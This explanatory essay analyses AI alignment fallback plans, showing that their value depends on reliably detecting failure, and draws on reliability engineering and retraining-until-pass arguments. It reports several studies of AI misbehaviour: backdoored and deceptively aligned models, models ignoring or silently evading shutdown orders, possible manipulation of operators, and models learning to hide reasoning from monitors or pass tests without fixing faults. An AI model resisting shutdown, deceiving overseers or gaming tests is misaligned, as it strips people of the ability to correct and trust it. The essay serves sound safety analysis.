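# Fallback plans that depend on detecting the failure of a primary alignment method

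## What is a fallback plan, and why does it need a trigger?

In AI safety, a fallback plan is what a developer will do if its main method for making an AI system behave as intended fails. Developers want such plans because no available method is certain to work.

The most familiar alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, review seven alignment methods and hold that each has failure modes, meaning conditions in which there is a real chance that it does not provide safety. Human feedback can fail, for example, when a task is so hard that raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

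When an alignment method fails, the system pursues something other than what its developers intended. The failure can be obvious, as when a chatbot insults its users or explains how to build a weapon, but it can also be hidden. A model may learn to behave well in situations like those in its training and differently elsewhere. A capable model might even act as though it shared its developers' aims in order to be deployed, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Dung and Mai point to a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a particular piece of text. Several standard alignment techniques, applied together, could not remove this behavior.

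Four fallbacks come up often. A developer can retrain the model with different data or rewards. It can roll back, withdrawing the faulty model and returning to an earlier version. It can pause training or use of the system until someone understands the problem. Or it can switch to another alignment method it has kept ready. These fallbacks differ greatly in cost and speed, but none of them starts until somebody has concluded that something is wrong.

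### A method held in reserve

Dung and Mai describe a fallback plan in which developers switch methods. Most of their paper concerns methods that a developer applies together, so that one may work if another fails. But they also see value in keeping some methods in reserve, and give resistance to shutdown as an example. They write that it is not yet clear whether or when current training will produce systems that resist being switched off. If this resistance does "become recognizable as a major problem in AI systems", it would help to be able to switch to a training method that makes it less likely.

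The proposed replacement is the POST agent, which was first tested in a small simulated world in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024). *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) explains the reasoning. A trajectory is one possible "life" of an AI agent, from its start to its shutdown, and a POST agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. It prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, so it still tries to do its task well. It has no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one, so it will not give up anything to delay shutdown. To train such an agent, the developer gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and no memory of its earlier choices, so it earns the most reward by choosing a length at random.

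This seems a sensible plan, but it depends heavily on the problem being "recognizable", because the POST method protects no one until somebody recognises the problem and uses it. Thornley lists four reasons why ordinary training might fail to produce agents that accept shutdown, and one of them is that we cannot check whether an agent has learned the right lesson. If we cannot check this, we have good reason to want a reserve method, but just as much reason to doubt that anyone will know when to use it.

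### An "or" with an "and" inside it

Call the primary method A and the fallback B. It is tempting to read the plan like this:

*A works, or B works.*

An "or" statement (a disjunction) is a comfortable thing to rely on, because it is false only when both halves are false. What Dung and Mai describe has a different shape:

*A works, or (A fails, and someone notices, and notices in time, and those in charge act, and B works).*

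The part in brackets is a conjunction, so every condition in it must hold. The trigger is everything between the failure of the primary method and the start of the fallback.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | failure probability | the chance that the primary method fails |
| s | sensitivity | the chance that someone notices a failure at all, given that it exists |
| t | timeliness | the chance that a noticed failure comes to light early enough for the fallback to prevent the harm |
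| a | action probability | the chance that those in charge start the fallback after a timely warning |
| d | trigger reliability | the chance that a failure sets off the fallback in time: d = s × t × a |
| r | fallback reliability | the chance that the fallback works once someone has started it |
| f | false alarm rate | the chance that people or tests flag a sound system as failed |

Each link is conditional on the ones before it: t counts only the failures that someone noticed, a only those that someone noticed in time, and r only the cases in which the fallback began. So the links multiply without any assumption that they are independent. The chance that the plan as a whole fails is

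risk = p × (1 − d × r).

The naive reading leaves out d and gives p × (1 − r), which is correct only if the trigger never fails.

The formula omits the false alarm rate because a false alarm does not let a failure through. However, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that POST training greatly reduces performance because a fully trained POST agent chooses the short run as often as the long one, even where a longer run would let it achieve far more. A developer that switches to the fallback because of a false alarm loses that performance needlessly. A developer worried about this loss will require stronger evidence before it calls anything a major problem, which tends to lower s along with f.

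### What would count as recognizing the problem

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured this case by inserting an instruction to stop into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks and observing what the model did next. It ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which could check a digital signature to confirm that the order was genuine. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. In separate runs on those tasks without the signature check, Qwen's rate was 47.5 per cent, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent.

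Dung and Mai name no rate at which the switch should happen, and people who know the evidence well disagree about what it shows. Before these results came out, Thorstad reviewed an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They had told models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Thorstad was unimpressed because nothing harmful depended on the task, and an explicit instruction to comply brought the rate down to 2 per cent or less in two of those three models. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in the models it tested by telling them how to carry out the shutdown.

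The newer tests address part of this, since some models kept working even after confirming that the order was genuine. But they don't address his main point, because they also used ordinary software jobs with no prospect of catastrophe. So in late 2026, two careful readers could look at the same figures and disagree about whether Dung and Mai's condition has been met, and the fallback method would go unused while they argued.

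Some of the resistance is also easy to overlook. In the runs without a signature check, 77 per cent of the non-compliant responses contained no registered refusal or request for delay. The agent carried on with its task, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the non-compliance. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot catch an agent that manipulates its operator into never ordering a shutdown; such an agent would score as perfectly compliant.

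The later links are also difficult. To change the training method, a developer has to train a model again, which takes time. The developer also has to turn off the old model to replace it, which is harder if the fault is that the model resists shutdown.

The results so far on r are encouraging but small in scale. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on grids no larger than five by five squares, then tested them on new grids. The agents collected about three quarters of the coin value available for the length of run they chose, and scored about 0.75 out of 1 on how evenly they randomised between lengths. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar puzzles did better, scoring 1.0 and 0.96 on the same two measures. In newer results for the same paper, the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown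 was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for a Qwen model and from 0.53 to 0.00 for a Llama model. It is still unknown whether the method would work as well on a much more capable system in a realistic setting.

### Spare tyres and twin engines

Engineers have long called this arrangement standby redundancy. IALA's *Standby redundancy*, an entry in a dictionary of marine navigation aids, defines it as an arrangement in which the alternative is "inoperative until needed" and comes on when the primary means fails. A car's spare tyre is an everyday example. It helps only if the driver notices the puncture, pulls over in time and fits the spare, and only if the spare isn't flat too.

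By contrast, both engines of an airliner run from take-off, so if one stops, the other is already producing thrust. The pilots will have plenty to do, but the second engine's thrust doesn't depend on anyone detecting the failure.

The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* gives two ways a two-unit standby system can succeed, and they have the same form as the plan above. In the first, the working unit lasts the whole mission and the sensing and switching equipment keeps working. In the second, the working unit fails, the sensor detects the failure, the switch brings in a spare that has not degraded while waiting, and the spare lasts for the rest of the mission. The equipment matters even in the first case because a switch that fails open can disconnect a working unit.

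Guesmi and Madbouly (2024), in *Evaluation of the Reliability of a Standby Redundancy System Under Real Conditions*, work out how much the detector is worth. They assume that the device and its spare fail at the same constant rate and that the detector fails at a constant rate of its own. The average lifetime of the whole arrangement is then

T × (1 + c × k/(k + 1)),

where T is the average lifetime of one device alone, c is the probability that the switch works, and k is the device's failure rate divided by the detector's. With a perfect detector and a perfect switch, the spare doubles the lifetime. If the detector breaks down as often as the device it watches, k is 1 and the spare adds only half a lifetime. Guesmi and Madbouly conclude that a detector is as good as ideal once it fails about a hundred times less often than the device. They also remark that most earlier studies simply assumed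 ideal detectors and switches, which is the naive reading of a fallback plan in another field. The worry itself is old. Reliability engineers have recognised since 1969 that a fault which the recovery machinery misses can spread and bring down a system with plenty of working spares, a problem that they call *Imperfect Fault Coverage*.

Dung and Mai calculate that ten alignment methods, each of which fails one time in ten, would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, though much of their paper gives reasons to think they are not. This calculation applies to an AI system only if all ten methods operate at once. It doesn't apply to ten fallbacks held in reserve, because none of them will be used if the failure that should trigger them goes unnoticed.

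The same method can serve as a built-in safeguard or as a fallback. Thornley presents POST as a "third line of defence", meant to keep an agent open to shutdown even if the rest of its training has gone wrong. If a developer builds it in from the start and it works, nobody has to notice that the other training failed. Dung and Mai instead propose it as a fallback, which developers would use after detecting that their primary method had failed.

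### The plan in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the primary method fails with probability p = 0.2 and that the fallback is good, with r = 0.9. The naive estimate of the risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

A trigger might have links that each seem fairly reliable, such as s = 0.7, t = 0.8 and a = 0.8. Their product d is 0.448, so fewer than half of all failures trigger the fallback in time. The risk is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.448 × 0.9), or about 0.12, six times the naive figure.

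In a thousand imaginary systems, the primary method fails in 200. Nobody ever notices the failure in 60 of those, the warning comes too late in 28, and nobody acts on a timely warning in about 22. The fallback begins in the remaining 90 or so and fails in 9. About 119 systems therefore end in harm, and in 110 of them nobody had started the fallback in time.

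## How far does an unreliable trigger limit what fallbacks can add?

Even a perfect fallback would have saved only nine of those 119 systems, because in the other 110 it never started in time.

The formula splits in the same way:

p × (1 − d × r) = p(1 − d) + p × d × (1 − r).

The term p(1 − d) is the probability that the primary method fails without triggering the fallback, and p × d × (1 − r) is the probability that it fails and triggers the fallback, but the fallback doesn't fix the failure. A perfect fallback has r = 1, which removes the second term and leaves a minimum risk of p(1 − d). With the earlier figures of p = 0.2 and d = 0.448, this minimum is about 0.110. If the fallback already works nine times in ten when triggered (r = 0.9), perfecting it lowers the risk only from 0.119 to 0.110.

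A fallback removes a share d × r of the original risk, where d is the probability that the trigger works and r is the probability that the fallback then succeeds. That share can't exceed d, so if the trigger works half the time, even a perfect fallback only halves the risk. Cutting the risk tenfold requires a trigger that works at least 90% of the time, and cutting it a hundredfold requires at least 99%. These are minimum requirements because they assume that the fallback never fails.

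*Reliability Analysis of a 1-out-of-n Cold Standby Redundant System* (2025) derives the same structure for a device with several spares and a switch that may fail. It multiplies the reliability the spares would add if the switch were perfect by the reliability of the switch. The result is a lower bound, because it uses the switch's reliability at the end of the mission, when the switch is most worn, although some changeovers happen earlier. For a fallback plan, the gain with a perfect trigger is p × r, and the real gain is d times that.

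### More fallbacks

A developer might respond by preparing several fallbacks, switching to a third training method if the second also fails, then to a fourth. To see how much this helps, suppose that each method fails with probability p and that each failure triggers the next method with probability d.

Let G be the risk from a chain of some given length, and put one more method in front of it. The new method fails with probability p. If it fails, there is a chance 1 − d that nobody starts the next method, and harm follows. Otherwise the old chain takes over, and that fails with probability G. So

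G(next) = p[(1 − d) + d × G].

A single method with no fallback has G = p. With p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the recursion gives:

- no fallback: 0.2
- one fallback: 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12
- two fallbacks: 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.112
- three fallbacks: 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.112) = 0.1112.

The figures are settling down. To find where they settle, set G(next) equal to G and solve:

limit = p(1 − d)/(1 − p × d).

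Here the limit is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Each added fallback closes nine tenths of the remaining gap to that limit, so the first one provides almost all the benefit.

With an endless supply of imperfect fallbacks, the limit is slightly higher than the floor of 0.1 that one perfect fallback would reach, because an imperfect fallback can also fail without anyone noticing. The primary method fails without a timely response in 0.1 of cases. The first fallback takes over and does the same in another 0.01, the second in another 0.001, and so on, for a total of about 0.111.

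With a single fallback and d = 0.9, the risk is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.056, about half that of an endless chain with d = 0.5. A single fallback beats that chain once d exceeds about 0.556. Raising the trigger's reliability by six percentage points from 0.5 therefore reduces risk more than adding every fallback after the first.

### The same limit for machines

Schäbe and Shubinsky (2015) prove in *Bounds for the Reliability of Different Redundant Systems* that, even with enough money and space, a designer cannot make a system as reliable as desired by adding redundancy unless switching is perfect. Their main example is a telecommunications network, where additional links allow traffic to be rerouted when a link or node fails.

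They assume that there are unlimited spares and that all components have independent lifetimes drawn from the same distribution, with a finite average. Each time a component fails, there is a fixed probability γ that the changeover to the next one also fails, because the detector misses the fault, the switch sticks, or both. So γ corresponds to 1 − d. But the changeover in a network is automatic, whereas in a plan for AI, 1 − d also has to include the chance that people hesitate or decide to ignore the warning.

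Their first case is hot standby, in which the spares run under full load from the beginning. Let F be the chance that one component has failed by a certain time. The probability that exactly k − 1 changeovers succeed before one fails is γ(1 − γ) to the power k − 1. The system is then down only if all k components it could reach have failed, which has probability F to the power k. Multiplying the two and adding up over every k gives

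γF/(1 − (1 − γ)F).

If F = p and γ = 1 − d, this is exactly the limit for an endless chain of fallbacks. A hot standby spare in this model is already running but still has to be connected, unlike the airliner's second engine, which was producing thrust all along.

In cold standby, the spares don't age while they wait, so their lifetimes add up. As spares are added, the system's average lifetime approaches m/γ, where m is the average lifetime of one component and γ is the probability that a changeover fails. If half of all changeovers fail, the system uses two components on average before a changeover fails, however many spares remain. If one in ten fails, it uses ten. With hot standby and a constant failure rate, the averages are only about 1.4 and 2.6 component lifetimes, because the spares can fail while they wait.

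Schäbe and Shubinsky conclude that improving the switching eventually becomes more worthwhile than adding spares. They don't say when, since that depends on costs, but the example with p = 0.2 and d = 0.5 gives a rough idea. Adding a second fallback lowers the risk by 0.008. With only one fallback, raising d by five percentage points lowers the risk by the same amount, and raising it by half a percentage point matches the gain from adding a third fallback. It seems unlikely that developing and testing another alignment method would usually cost less than raising d by that much.

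### Fault coverage

Reliability engineers study this problem as fault coverage. Wu, in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, defines coverage as the probability that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. Taken literally, this corresponds to d × r, because a system with a faulty spare doesn't recover. However, many models of spares count the spare's own failures separately and use coverage only for finding the fault and switching over, which corresponds to d. The difference matters when someone uses a coverage figure from one calculation in another.

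The concept grew out of early work on fault-tolerant computers. *Imperfect Fault Coverage* dates the concept's wide recognition to 1969, while Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, credits a 1967 report by Roth and colleagues with bringing the probabilistic version into reliability assessment. Arnold (1973), at Bell Telephone Laboratories, applied it in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model* to equipment that engineers had duplicated so that only two faults together could stop it. In practice, a few critical single faults could usually stop it too, and Arnold showed that even a small number of these could severely shorten the average time to failure.

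NASA wanted computers to fly airliners, and Bavuso gives the requirement as a failure probability of no more than one in a billion over ten hours. Nobody can test a computer for long enough to confirm a figure like that, so engineers had to calculate it. Even a small chance of an undetected fault can account for most of a failure probability that low. Bavuso divided coverage into detecting that something is wrong, isolating the faulty unit, and recovering. A fallback plan also needs to isolate the fault, because a developer may know that a model misbehaves without knowing whether the fault lies in the rewards, the data or the method, and the right fallback depends on which it is.

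Some faults also come and go, so a check at the wrong moment misses them. Similarly, an ordinary test would find nothing wrong with a model that misbehaves only when it sees a certain piece of text. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) discusses separate models of coverage for permanent, intermittent and transient errors.

### When another spare makes things worse

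Adding a method to a chain of fallbacks never raises the risk, but each one helps less than the one before. Engineers have repeatedly found machines, however, in which extra parts raise the risk.

In an early case reported by Bavuso, his group modelled a flight computer with ten processors, five data buses and either eight or ten memory modules. The version with ten memory modules was more likely to fail. He explained that the model treated any second fault during recovery from a first as fatal, and more modules meant more chances of a second fault. He added that redundancy would help again under a more forgiving assumption, so the result depended partly on a simplification.

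Later, *Optimal reliability of systems subject to imperfect fault-coverage* (Amari, Dugan and Misra, 1999) looked for the best amount of redundancy, and also allowed for single causes that disable several components at once. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (Myers, 2008) studied systems that have n units and work as long as at least k of them do. Over a wide range of realistic coverage values, with fairly reliable components, the best number of units was only two when each unit had its own coverage level, and four when the system chose between units mainly by voting. Each unit beyond that number made failure more likely.

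An extra unit protects against noticed faults but is also another possible source of unnoticed ones. Because all the units run at once, one unnoticed fault can bring down the whole system. For example, a faulty flight computer that nobody disconnects may keep sending bad commands, even with three good computers beside it.

A small calculation shows the two effects. Suppose that n units run together, that each fails with probability p, and that the system disconnects a failed unit in time with probability d. The system survives if no unit fails unnoticed and at least one unit still works. Its risk is then

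1 − [(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ − (p × d)ⁿ].

The table compares this with a chain in which only one method operates at a time, using p = 0.2 throughout.

| Units or methods in total | Chain, d = 0.5 | All running, d = 0.5 | Chain, d = 0.9 | All running, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.272 | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.344 | 0.025 | 0.079 |
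| endless | 0.111 | 1 | 0.024 | 1 |

When the trigger works half the time, adding a second running unit doesn't reduce the risk, and adding a third increases it. When the trigger works nine times in ten, three units are best. With much more reliable parts, such as p = 0.01 and d = 0.99, the risk is 2.98 in ten thousand with two units and 3.01 with three. This agrees with Myers's finding that two units are best.

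Wu found the same effect in a real design problem, the electronics that connect a flight computer to an aircraft's control surfaces. When coverage isn't extremely high, the chance of failure is roughly the number of running units, times the chance that any one of them fails during the flight, times the chance that the system mishandles the failure, which is one minus the coverage. Four units that voted had a coverage of 0.992, and three had 0.99. Four times 0.008 is 0.032, while three times 0.01 is 0.030, so the version with three units was slightly safer. Wu estimated that raising coverage from 0.99 to 0.999 could reduce the chance of failure about tenfold, far more than changing the number of units did.

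These results best fit a developer that runs several AI systems side by side, each with enough access to do serious damage on its own. If one goes wrong unnoticed, the good behaviour of the others doesn't undo the harm. The results don't count against keeping alignment methods in reserve, because a training method that nobody has used yet can't cause harm unnoticed. It therefore belongs in the chain columns of the table. The results also don't show that applying several methods to one model is dangerous, since a safeguard that fails usually doesn't weaken the others.

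Engineers still disagree about how much redundancy is too much. In their review *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage*, Levitin, Ng and colleagues (2013) say that adding redundancy can't raise reliability without limit. In *Optimal redundancies of parallel–series systems in irrelevancy coverage model*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that too many spares can lower reliability, but they find that a newer model of coverage generally leaves room for more spares than the standard one.

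In one design, triple modular redundancy, a poor trigger does surprisingly little damage. Three copies of a component do the same work and the majority decides the output, so one faulty copy is outvoted whether or not anyone has identified it. *Software Tool Combining Fault Masking with User-Defined Recovery Strategies* (2014) gives a formula for adding one spare to such a system. If each copy works with probability 0.8, the three copies without a spare fail with probability 0.104. A spare lowers this to 0.046 even if the system identifies the faulty copy and switches in the spare only half the time, and a perfect trigger lowers it to 0.027.

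An unreliable trigger removes most of a fallback's benefit in some designs and much less in others, depending on whether a fault causes harm before somebody finds it. In a system whose copies vote, the vote holds the first fault in check, which gives the system time to find the bad copy. The reserve methods in an AI fallback plan don't provide this protection, but always-on layers may provide some of it, because they work before anyone has noticed a failure.

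### Where to spend the effort

Suppose a developer with one fallback and a limited budget can improve either the trigger or the fallback. The risk is p(1 − d × r), so a small increase in d lowers it by p × r times that increase, and a small increase in r lowers it by p × d times that increase. If equal increases in d and r cost the same, the developer should improve the trigger first when d is smaller than r, and the fallback first when r is smaller.

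In the thousand-system example, d was 0.448 and r was 0.9. Raising d by ten percentage points would lower the risk by 0.018, while raising r by ten points would lower it by 0.009. Improving the trigger is therefore the better choice unless each point of d takes more than twice the resources of a point of r.

Detection has no value if the fallback doesn't work. If the chance of detecting a failure (d) and the chance that the fallback then works (r) can together rise to some fixed total, their product is largest when they are equal. Raising d beyond that point at the expense of r lowers the product. For a total of 1.4, an even split gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45.

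The same reasoning applies to the steps within the trigger, since d = s × t × a. With s = 0.7, t = 0.8 and a = 0.8, noticing (s) is the least reliable step and the best one to improve first. Even perfect timing (t) and perfect action (a) would leave d at 0.7. A company might spend heavily on emergency procedures, which improve t and a, while its tests still miss three failures in ten.

In a longer chain, the first trigger matters most. With two fallbacks, p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, an extra percentage point of reliability in the first trigger helps eleven times as much as one in the second, because the second matters only if the primary method has failed, someone has acted on that failure, and the first fallback has also failed. Wu similarly concluded that good use of redundancy in aircraft depends above all on handling the first failure.

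The developer could instead improve the primary method. Lowering p by one percentage point lowers the risk by 1 − d × r of a point, about 0.6 in the thousand-system example, whereas raising d by a point lowers it by only 0.18. But lowering p by a point may be much harder than raising d by a point. The comparison is mainly useful as a warning against accepting a worse primary method because a fallback exists, since most of the extra failures would remain uncorrected when the trigger is unreliable.

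All of these comparisons assume, perhaps too optimistically, that the additional failures a better trigger would catch are as easy to fix as those it already catches. If a new test finds only subtle failures, and the fallback works badly on those, d rises while r falls.

### Which way the assumptions err

The formula for one fallback doesn't assume independence, but it is easy to use the wrong value for r. Testing the fallback on ordinary models measures its general performance, which may be better than its performance on the problems that defeated the primary method.

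The chain assumes that methods fail independently, which probably makes it too optimistic. Let q be the chance that a method fails given that the previous one failed. The limit then becomes p(1 − d)/(1 − q × d). With p = 0.2, d = 0.5 and q = 0.6, one fallback leaves a risk of 0.16 instead of 0.12, and an endless chain leaves 0.143 instead of 0.111. If q is 1, fallbacks do not reduce the risk. Dung and Mai similarly point out that if a developer applies ten methods together, each with a failure rate of one in ten, and they always fail in the same cases, the combined rate is still one in ten.

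Their review suggests which fallbacks have a high q. They found that training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor have nearly all the same weaknesses. For example, all three may fail if a model learns early to fake good behaviour. A developer who switches from one to another may therefore be repeating essentially the same approach. Dung and Mai expect fewer shared weaknesses from Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. However, they think it would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future, and they describe their whole analysis as exploratory.

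The model also assumes that each trigger succeeds or fails independently, which errs slightly the other way. If the same team used the same tests every time, and so caught either every failure in the chain or none, an endless chain would reach the floor of 0.1 instead of stopping at 0.111. This correction is small compared with the effect of shared weaknesses.

The model also uses a single d for every failure. If d is a proper average, this gives the right number of uncured failures for a fallback that works equally well on all of them. But it can badly understate the harm if the worst AI failures are also the hardest to notice, because the average counts a rude answer and an attempt at sabotage equally. *Towards an extensive set of criteria for safety and cyber-security evaluation* similarly criticizes error coverage in computing for not distinguishing between kinds of failure. Engineers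 in that field consider silent data corruption the most severe kind, since users trust a wrong output when nothing indicates an error.

d may also change along the chain. A team that has just found one failure may look harder for the next, which would raise d. But repeated retraining can teach a model to pass the tests without fixing the fault, which would lower d.

The fallback may also deteriorate while on standby. *Continuity of GNSS as a critical attribute for safety applications* models a vehicle that finds its position by satellite and keeps a second unit, such as a motion sensor, in reserve. The system can fail if the second unit already has a hidden fault when the main unit breaks down. Similarly, a tested rollback may fail because the older model no longer works with software that has changed since the test, and the developer would find out only when the rollback is needed. An old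 estimate of r is therefore likely to be too high.

False alarms, which the formula leaves out, can cause harm in a fallback plan as well as reduce performance. Wu lists them, along with needless reconfiguration, among the risks that coverage has to account for. Suppose that tests wrongly flag one sound system in ten, that the developer replaces every flagged system, and that the replacement fails one time in five. With p = 0.2, this adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016 to the risk, twice the amount that the second fallback removed in the chain with d = 0.5. Pausing the system avoids this danger because it doesn't replace a sound system with a new and possibly faulty one.

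## Can a developer keep retraining until the tests pass?

Retraining is an unusual fallback because a developer can use it again and again. The developer discards each model that fails its tests and trains another, until one passes. If the tests come before release and the developer never releases a model that fails, the warning always comes in time and the developer always acts on it, so t and a are both 1 and d equals s. The safety of the released model then depends on how well the tests separate good models from bad ones.

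### The first model to pass

In an example Matt MacDermott gave in March 2025, nine in ten attempts produce a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues something its developers did not intend. The test fails 90% of misaligned models and passes 90% of aligned ones.

In a hundred attempts, nine of the ten aligned models pass, and so do nine of the ninety misaligned ones. The first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18 in a hundred models pass, the developer needs 5.6 attempts on average to get one that does.

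That is much better than 10%, but still a poor basis for releasing a powerful system. MacDermott accepts that the real numbers could be worse. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, so the first model to pass has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

In general, a misaligned model passes with probability p(1 − s) on each attempt, and an aligned model passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Otherwise the model fails and the loop starts again with the same chances. The probability that the first model to pass is misaligned is therefore

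p(1 − s)/[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If the test never fails a sound model, f is 0 and the expression becomes p(1 − s)/(1 − p × s), which equals the limit for an endless chain of fallbacks when d = s. The expression doesn't depend on the number of attempts. A developer who is willing to train a hundred models is more likely to end up with one that passes, but that model is no more likely to be aligned than one that passed on the first try. Only a better test or a better training method can make a passing model more likely to be aligned.

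False alarms matter more here than they did for a single fallback. If the false alarm rate f rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in MacDermott's example, the risk after a pass rises from 50% to 64%, because the developer discards half of the few good models and replaces them with new ones, most of which are bad.

To make up for such a poor training method and give a 99% chance that the first model to pass is aligned, the test would have to catch about 999 in 1,000 misaligned models, with f still at 0.1. Retraining until a model passes works much better when the method is already decent. With the earlier figures of p = 0.2 and s = 0.7, and f = 0.1, it cuts the risk of misalignment from 20% to 7.7% and takes 1.3 attempts on average.

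A developer could also use several tests. If three tests are each as good as MacDermott's, and their errors are independent, a model that passes all three has a nearly 99% probability of being aligned. The developer would need an average of 13.6 attempts to get such a model. But independence is a strong assumption, because a model that can look good on one test may well look good on the others. If 5% of misaligned models can pass every test, and each test still catches 90% of misaligned models overall, then passing all three raises the probability of alignment only to about 62%.

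### Discarding a model or training it to pass

So far the developer has used the test only to decide which models to keep. The developer could instead build it into training by penalising the model whenever it fails. MacDermott argues that this is very different, and much worse.

MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to pass while staying misaligned. Training makes many small changes in whatever direction reduces the penalty, so it will probably make that one. The model then passes, but the chance that it is aligned is still about 10%. He grants that this isn't a strict proof, since the result depends on the path that training takes. If the developer instead discards models that fail, the 50% figure follows directly from the assumptions.

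He compares this to looking for someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a phrase, those who can probably speak French. But if you announce the phrase in advance and offer a million pounds for translating it, people who speak no French will look it up.

Real development falls somewhere between the two. Developers try training methods similar to those that produced high-scoring models, rather than drawing methods at random. This optimizes for the test to some degree, even if no model ever trains on it. MacDermott answers that machine learning researchers have long chosen models this way, and that overfitting to the test is usually a much smaller problem than it would be if they trained on it directly.

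Training on a detector can make it less informative, and so can training that doesn't use it. For example, a monitor can look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that a model trained only to give safe-looking answers may learn to make its reasoning look safe as well.

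Keeping a test out of training also takes discipline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer not to train models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to "look nice", because monitoring depends on that reasoning being authentic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic mistakenly exposed this reasoning to training more than once. Redwood speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. OpenAI has disclosed a similar accident. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training trajectories (recorded attempts at tasks) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That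 share is small, but it means a developer can believe a test is fresh when the model has already had some practice at it.

### When training on the signal is the better choice

MacDermott's critics replied that a developer should care about the model it ends up with, and that an uncorrupted test is only one way to get a good one. Their point is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes).

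In his example this is 1/9 × 9, which gives even odds, or a 50% chance that a model that passes is aligned. Training on the signal can do better or worse than that. If it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but ruins the test, so that every model passes, the developer gets an aligned model 60% of the time and needs only one attempt. But if it raises the share only to 30%, and aligned models become only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 46% chance of being aligned.

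*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some signals and holding others back. It notes that ordinary alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, already train on signals of good behaviour, and cites a few results suggesting that training against detectors may be safe if the detectors are strong and varied enough. But the held-back signals are useful only if they still catch faults that training has hidden from the others. Researchers could measure this by planting a flaw in models, training them against one detection method, and checking how much worse the other methods become. Without such measurements, a developer whose model stops failing tests will find it hard to tell whether training fixed the fault or only hid it.

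A company may also be unable to keep retraining because a large training run costs so much that it can afford only a few. With three attempts in MacDermott's example, there is a 55% chance that no model passes. If the company then releases its last failure because it needs something to sell, the overall chance that it releases an aligned model is about 23%. A company with so few attempts has a strong reason to improve the first one, even if that makes the test somewhat less reliable.

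The critics also suggest using failures to compare training methods. If tests on smaller runs show that one method produces good models more often than another, a developer can use the better method for the expensive run. This is more useful than picking at random from the same list of methods each time, but it depends on the small models failing in the same ways as the large one.

### Attempts that share causes

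The loop also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. But a company usually builds successive models with much the same data, staff and ideas. If several have failed, the most likely explanation may be that the whole approach is bad.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, with 19% of attempts producing an aligned model, or hard, with only 1% doing so. The average is still 10%, and the test is the same as before. The developer doesn't know which is true, but each failed test is evidence that alignment is hard.

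| Failures before the first pass | Chance that alignment is fairly easy, before the pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 29% | 38% |
| 10 | 15% | 25% |

A model that passes on the eleventh attempt is therefore half as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. A developer who always retrains until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 38% of the time, instead of 50%. Here, unlike in the simple loop, a long run of failures is a reason to doubt that the model that finally passes is aligned, so the developer should decide in advance how many failures to accept before stopping.

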